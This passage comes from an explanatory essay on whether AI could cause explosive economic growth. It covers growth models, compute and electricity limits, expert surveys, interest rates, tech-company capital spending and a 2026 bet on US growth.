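To cut growth from 15% a year to 10%, attacks would have to destroy or prevent an additional 4.3% of output every year. In the American economy, the loss would be about $1.5 trillion in the first year and roughly twice as large a share of output in the second. The losses would have to keep growing faster than the economy, because after a single disaster growth would resume from a lower level.

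Defending against cyberattacks is expensive too. In The National Memo's *The AI Boom Will Arrive When Everyone Has To Buy New Antivirus Software*, Dean Baker expects AI-assisted hackers to force companies and governments to spend enormous sums on security. That spending uses workers and computers that could have produced something else, even if some of it counts towards GDP. Fear of attacks may reduce growth more by slowing adoption. A bank that fears an attack may refuse to give AI agents access to its systems, and so miss the productivity gain even though no attack has harmed it.

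### Models in which the constraints don't hold

Some models produce much faster growth even though they include costs and bottlenecks. The research group Epoch AI released one, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), in 2025. In GATE, investment buys computing power and research into better chips and software, and these let AI automate more tasks. Automation raises output, some of which pays for more investment. Tasks are complements, as in Anthropic's model, and investing very quickly costs extra.

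According to the magazine article *Eureka all day long*, annual growth in GATE passes 20% once AI can automate about a third of tasks, and keeps rising. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI does a similar share of the work, but growth reaches only 15%. The obvious difference is that GATE reinvests the early gains in better AI, whereas in Anthropic's scenarios more output can't speed up AI's progress.

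Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that surges in growth come more easily in GATE than they expected, and that the model justifies much larger investment in AI than companies are making. Ho told the magazine that the model was "definitely wrong" but that it was hard to say where. Economists quoted in the same article think the model exaggerates the incentive to invest in research. A company that pays for a better algorithm captures only part of the benefit, because competitors soon copy it. GATE is therefore better evidence of what an economy could do if it invested well than of what companies will do.

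Simulations by the research organisation RAND give a less dramatic result. From 2025 to 2045, an economy that adopts AI agents grows on average 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one that limits AI to tools. Added to today's 2% growth, that would be close to 6% a year. According to RAND, the difference would make the agent economy nearly four times larger by 2045.

#### The price of an artificial worker

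Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth could be explosive even if technology stopped improving. They assume that AI can do everything a worker does, so firms can add workers by buying hardware. Growth in their simple model exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of the hardware for one artificial worker and s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimate that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²² operations a year, and that a dollar of hardware provided 2 × 10¹⁸. Dividing the first by the second gives $15,000 per worker. The required saving rate is then 20%, which many Western countries have achieved.

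The result depends heavily on that price. At $30,000 per worker the required saving rate is 32%, and at $50,000 it is 46%. The formula also assumes that machines lose far less than 30% of their value a year. If all capital lost 20% a year, the saving rate needed at $15,000 would rise from 20% to 33%. Countries such as China have saved at that rate, but the United States has not for a long time. The brain estimate may also be badly wrong as a guide to AI, since software may need a very different amount of computation to do a person's work.

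Erdil and Besiroglu weigh nine objections and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth. They consider regulation a serious objection, but think that preventing explosive growth would usually require lasting global cooperation, which is hard to maintain when a country can gain so much by abandoning it. They complain that critics who cite scarce resources rarely calculate how much growth those resources would allow.

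Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris as saying that producing 30 times as much would take more of today's resources than the world has. This is true of an economy that simply gets bigger, and Morris concludes that very deep changes would be needed. But the argument doesn't show how fast the economy could grow before those resources ran short, or how quickly people would find substitutes. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

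### Chips and electricity

So far, computing has expanded faster than any of these models requires. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, as reported in the newsletter Import AI. Spending grew by over 140% a year, while computing capacity grew by over 200%. When better software is also counted, AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year.

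Most of the growth in computing capacity came from higher spending. If spending multiplies by 2.4 a year and capacity by 3, each dollar buys only about 25% more computing than the year before. Spending can't keep growing that fast. It was 0.7% of American GDP in 2025, and at that rate it would equal all of GDP in about six years if the economy grew normally. Once spending levels off as a share of GDP, capacity will grow only about 25% a year faster than GDP, unless chips start improving faster.

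In a model by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, AI eventually takes over all the weak links, which he calls bottlenecks, and output then grows at the same rate as computing power. Long-run growth is then limited by how fast the economy can add computers instead of by human labour.

Supply is another limit. The IMF's Tenreyro warned that the AI supply chain is concentrated in a few countries and industries. A war or an export ban affecting one important supplier could therefore delay data centres everywhere. Trade in AI goods grew by 29% between 2023 and 2025, and without it, world trade would have grown by 4.6% instead of 8.3%.

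Electricity is growing much more slowly than computing. In its November 2026 outlook, which Asianet Newsable summarised, the International Energy Agency projects that data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. Late grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment are holding the industry back. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies have planned far more data centre capacity than the grid can now support, and the agency does not expect them to build all of it.

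As a rough calculation, suppose AI facilities use 100 terawatt-hours at first (an invented figure) and 480 five years later, an almost fivefold increase. If the world's computing capacity tripled every year, as America's has been doing, it would grow 243-fold in the same five years. The energy needed for each computation would then have to fall by a factor of 50, or by more than half every year. If it doesn't fall that fast, growth in computing must slow down or power companies must build faster than the agency expects.

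Shortages of chips and power don't permanently limit the size of the economy, since companies can build more chip factories and power stations. But those take years to build, and because the delay recurs with every round of expansion, it limits how fast the economy can grow as well as postponing the date of a singularity.

### How fast capital can multiply

Suppose that machines can do all work, including building more machines. Output is then proportional to capital. If the economy invests a share s of its output, its capital is worth v years of output and a fraction δ wears out each year, growth is

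g = s/v − δ

In Anthropic's figures, the capital stock is worth 3.5 years of output, and 5% of it wears out each year. Investing 24.5% of output then gives 2% growth, the rate in the economy without AI. The table shows how growth depends on the other two numbers.

| Capital stock, in years of output | Invest 25% of output | Invest 50% | Invest 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (today) | 2% | 9% | 16% |
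| 2 | 7.5% | 20% | 32.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 45% | 70% |

At today's ratio of capital to output, full automation would bring a singularity by Nordhaus's definition only if the economy invested almost 88% of its output. With less investment, automation would also have to make each dollar of capital produce much more. That is plausible, because robots can work all night and much of today's capital consists of houses and roads that a machine economy could do without for a while.

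*The AI Industrial Explosion*, by the physicist Damon Binder, uses government tables of what each American industry buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it concentrated on the industries most important for reproducing itself. With no other improvement in technology, it could double in about a year. In the formula, this is like investing all output with a capital stock worth slightly less than one year of output. If the economy invested only half its output, it would grow about 47% a year.

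Binder's estimate is a maximum and assumes full automation. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed him about it in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. The person who reposted the interview on a forum commented that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. An economy that invested everything would also leave people with nothing to consume.

Construction time lowers the ceiling further. If a new factory takes τ years to build, the factories opening today are ones that investors paid for τ years ago, when the economy was smaller. The formula becomes

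g = (s/v)/(1 + g)^τ − δ

The table applies it to an economy that invests half of its output and has a capital stock worth one year of output.

| Years from investment to production | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 19.5% |
| 5 | 17% |

A four-year wait is enough to keep this fully automated economy just below Nordhaus's threshold permanently. Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays of a few years reduced growth only slightly, but they spread each investment's effect over time, so some of it raised output at once. A fixed wait slows growth more. Data centres can open much sooner than power stations or chip factories, so growth might be very fast until the economy used up its spare electricity and chip-making capacity, and then slow to the pace at which it could build more. Robots that build faster than people do would raise that pace, and if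 construction times kept shrinking, the limit on growth would keep rising.

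## Checking dates against forecasts, interest rates and investment

A model's date depends on its assumptions, so it helps to compare that date with what other people expect. Some people have written down their forecasts. Investors also reveal their expectations through what they pay for long-term bonds or spend on data centres, and they lose money if they are wrong.

### What experts and the public forecast

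For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Everyone gave an overall forecast of American growth, then separate forecasts for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030.

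In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all the jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people, but firms don't have to be using it yet.

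On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
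| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The overall forecasts are close to Jones and Tonetti's slow case. In their fast case, growth exceeds 6% by 2030, well above any group's median forecast, even for a scenario of rapid AI progress. The typical economist thinks AI could outperform people at most tasks by 2030 and still leave growth in the late 2040s below its 1951–1973 average of 4.1%.

The economists' most common reason was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, falling immigration and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought rapid progress could itself reduce growth if it put many people out of work or caused unrest.

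Medians don't show extreme forecasts. Assuming rapid progress, the AI experts' combined answers gave roughly a one in ten chance of growth of 10% or more, and a few forecasts were far higher. The survey is therefore good evidence that most experts don't expect a singularity, but weaker evidence that they rule one out.

Self-selection may also have biased the answers. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but only 147, about 3%, finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. Adjusting the economists' answers for experience and location made little difference, but no adjustment can correct for unknown differences in opinion between those who answered and those who didn't. The superforecasters earned their reputation in geopolitical tournaments, which are weak evidence of their skill at predicting growth 25 years ahead. The answers also predate the jump in Anthropic's automated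 research between March and August 2026, which might have raised the odds of rapid progress.

### Why insiders and economists disagree

The best-known forecasts from people in AI are much higher. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth. Two early estimates by economists, both from 2023, are 1.5 percentage points from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. Moll and Imas cite the list as evidence that double-digit predictions are common among AI insiders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested growth of 10–15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested 30% or more in his essay *Situational Awareness*. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to allow for doublings of the economy in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a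 year.

Daron Acemoglu made one of the lower estimates in 2024. He calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or 0.7% over ten years, because most of the tasks it could affect were of low value, beyond its reliable abilities, or both. He was judging the AI of the time and its likely adoption over a decade, and many later estimates are higher. Economists at the OECD put the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study expect productivity growth to rise from about 1.0% to 1.2% in the late 2020s and 1.5% in the late 2040s. If AI caused the whole rise, its effect would be roughly three times Acemoglu's figure at first and nearly eight times later. Even the Anthropic Institute's modest scenario implies a productivity gain of about 0.7% by 2030. But some recent estimates are still low, such as the Penn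 Wharton Budget Model's 2025 projection that AI will raise GDP by only 1.5% by 2035.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the range of published forecasts at 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. Cunningham attributes this range to disagreement about how capable AI will become, and says forecasters mostly agree on the economics. If so, Acemoglu and the theorists of explosive growth are largely describing different technologies.

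Karger and colleagues tested this and found the opposite. The experts' long-run disagreement was mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether such AI would arrive. Opinions also differed more within each group than between groups. The AI experts and the economists had the same median forecast for the late 2020s, 2.5%, so the executives in the headlines are a poor guide to what their field thinks, or at least to what the respondents think.

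Moll and Imas suggest that, besides extrapolating from their own surroundings, insiders may engage in motivated reasoning or be swayed by the elegant mathematics of growth theory. Anyone who sells AI or owns shares in it has an obvious motive. Economists may also be biased, since their main argument is that AI will spread like earlier technologies.

### What interest rates should show

Investors' expectations might be more informative, because money depends on them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise well before a singularity. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, since an extra dollar will matter less to them then. Borrowers have to offer a higher rate to persuade them. In the simplest case the real rate is

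r = ρ + g/η

where g is the growth of consumption, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future out of impatience, and η measures how willing they are to move consumption from one year to another. Suppose ρ is 1% and η is 1. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real rate of 2%, while growth of 30% gives 31%. At Nordhaus's threshold of 20%, the rate is 21%, or 41% if η is 0.5 and 11% if η is 2.

Fear of extinction has the same effect, because people who doubt they will be alive in 30 years have less reason to save. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. High real rates would therefore not show whether investors expected riches or disaster, but low rates would suggest they expected neither.

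Chow and colleagues draw their evidence from inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of 0.53. At that average, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 20% would add about 9.5 points to real rates. This extrapolates far beyond the data, because Chow and colleagues excluded as outliers cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys. Changes in expected growth also explained at most a tenth of the variation in the changes in rates.

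Actual rates are far below such levels. The real yield on 30-year American government bonds was 2.7% in the spring of 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026). Rates over 30 to 50 years were also low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote the forum post that became the 2023 paper. They suggested that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong.

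A third possibility is that investors think a singularity is possible but not likely. The table shows the real yield on a 30-year bond in a hypothetical case where growth may jump from 2% to 20% a year and stay there, calculated using the formula with ρ = 1% and η = 1.

| Investors' probability of a singularity | If it would start in year 20 | If it would start in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
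| 10% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| 80% | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| 100% | 9.0% | 15.0% |

The yield barely moves at first because a bond is worth most to people in the future where they aren't rich. At a 20% probability of a singularity, nearly all of the bond's value comes from the 80% chance that there isn't one. So a yield of 2.7% is strong evidence that bond investors aren't close to certain of a singularity in the next 20 years, but we can't tell from it whether they think the probability is zero, 10% or 20%, because ordinary influences on interest rates are easily large enough to hide the difference.

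### Why rates could stay low anyway

Uncertainty weakens the signal further. If growth might be very high or very low, cautious people save more, which lowers interest rates. In Chow and colleagues' formula, this effect reduces the real rate by the variance of growth divided by 2η². Suppose η is 0.5 and AI raises expected growth from 2% to 5%, but also raises its standard deviation from almost nothing to 20 percentage points. Higher growth then adds 6 points to the real rate and uncertainty subtracts 8, so the rate falls even though people expect to be richer.

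The price also depends on who is trading. Chow and colleagues point out that the signal can still hold when households are short-sighted, provided that investors in financial markets look ahead. But a few well-informed traders may not be enough to move the price. To profit from a singularity in 20 years, they would have to bet against one of the world's largest bond markets and hold that bet until other investors agreed with them. In a March 2026 interview, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in interest rates.

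The most serious objection is that most bond buyers may not share in the gains. The g in the formula is the growth they expect in their own consumption. If the owners of AI companies get nearly everything, most savers may expect to be no better off, or to lose their jobs, and will want safe bonds even more. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model of this kind. According to his abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero and the extra return that investors demand on shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

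Market reactions to AI news fit the simple theory badly. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined American bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mostly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Under the simple theory, yields should have risen if good news about AI raised everyone's expected growth.

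In the simplest model, the average release cut expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. At that rate, 30 releases would have removed about 1.5 points, most of normal growth, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI may shift wealth to people who hold risky assets, as in Maresca's model, or to rich households that save a lot. It may also make government debt safer by improving the public finances. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) also covers models that anyone can download and modify. Yields moved in the opposite direction after those releases, so the total effect of AI news may be small.

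Long-run real rates have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, looked for the cause by adding up the changes in their estimates of the long-run rate over three-day windows around various kinds of news. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI releases. News about AI may reach investors gradually, through earnings reports and rumours, which their method would miss. But for now, the Stanford tracker's mild rating for real interest rates is poor evidence that investors expect an AI boom.

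### What AI spending implies

Technology companies seem far more optimistic than bond investors. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and about $380 billion in 2025. Forecasts put the total at $755 billion for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. They ask how much more productive AI would have to be for this spending to break even.

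In their model, the amount of AI equipment worth owning is proportional to its productivity. They assume that spending in 2022 just replaced what wore out. If a quarter of the equipment wears out every year, the firms then owned 155/0.25, or $620 billion worth. Now let productivity rise by a factor b. The firms expand their equipment to 620b and afterwards replace a quarter of it each year. Their total spending over the four years from 2024 to 2027 is

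620 × (b − 1 + 0.25 + 3 × 0.25b) = 2,452

which gives a b of about 2.7. This depends a good deal on 2027, for which no firm has published formal spending guidance. The same calculation for 2024–2026 alone gives 2.0.

The effect on GDP is modest at first because the AI sector starts at only about 3% of output, so making it 2.7 times as large adds about 5%. Wachter and Wachter then allow for another boom of the same size in 2029 and one more in 2030, each with a 50% chance.

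| Further booms | Probability | Cumulative GDP gain from AI | AI's share of output | Extra growth per year, 2024–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5.4% | 8% | 0.8% |
| One | 50% | 19.7% | 19% | 2.6% |
| Two | 25% | 58.2% | 39% | 6.8% |

The last column compounds the gain over seven years. Wachter and Wachter's own figure for the last row, 8.3%, is the total divided by seven. They call two further booms a "singularity", but growth would then average less than 10% a year, even with normal growth included. If the whole gain from both booms came in 2029 and 2030, AI would add about 22% in each of those years. Growth would briefly exceed Nordhaus's threshold, but it would fail any test that requires the faster growth to last.

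The spending data support only the first boom. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chances to represent maximum uncertainty, noting that forecasts are unsettled. On Metaculus, the median date for general AI moved from about 2060 to about 2028 in four years. For the period after 2030, they use share prices, which imply a 4% yearly chance of another boom and long-run growth of about 7% a year. They calculate that growth rate by subtracting a dividend yield of about 1% from a required return of about 8%. But companies also pay shareholders by buying back shares. If buybacks raised the total payout to 2.5%, the implied growth would be 5.5%.

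Wachter and Wachter emphasise that their method measures the boom that managers expect, and managers could be wrong, as they were when telecom companies laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s. Competition may also lead to overbuilding even if nobody is naive about the technology, since each firm may invest as if it will win a market that they can't all win. When Wachter and Wachter treated each firm as if it expected to be the only survivor, the implied boom still ranged from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. So competition alone doesn't explain the spending, though a shared mistake about AI still could. The estimates could also be too low if managers are too cautious, or if firms hold back investment to protect a monopoly.

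Low interest rates don't necessarily contradict this optimism. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the possibility of booms raises expected growth but also makes the future riskier. At a moderate level of risk aversion, the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point, even when AI already dominates the economy, while the extra return on shares rises by about 3 points. A company can therefore have good reason to spend hundreds of billions on a possible boom even if bond yields barely rise.

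### A bet that ends by 2034

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 that American growth would not become explosive by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $60,000 that it would. Moll staked $40,000 of the total against $10,000 from MacAskill. Under the terms, published as *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level recorded a year or more earlier. A rebound from a recession doesn't count, and AI systems are excluded from the population even if statisticians start including them.

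At odds of four to one, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of explosive growth is 20%. Economists in the survey gave even rapid AI progress only a 14% chance. Those who bet on explosive growth presumably put its chance above 20%, because the bet, like a bond, would pay them when everyone is already rich and money matters least. MacAskill avoids part of this problem because his winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks.

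The bet tests only some of the earliest dates. In Davidson and colleagues' six-year simulation, for example, software research is fully automated at the end of 2028 and output becomes infinite at the end of 2034. If growth follows a simple hyperbola from 3%, output in the last quarter of 2033 is only about 12% higher than a year before, so MacAskill's side loses the bet a year before the singularity. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, with growth of 15.4% in 2030, would be almost exactly at the bet's threshold. Jones and Tonetti's fast case would still be well short of it.

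MacAskill's side can win as soon as official figures show a qualifying quarter. If no quarter qualifies, Moll's side wins in early 2034, when the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate for the last quarter of 2033.
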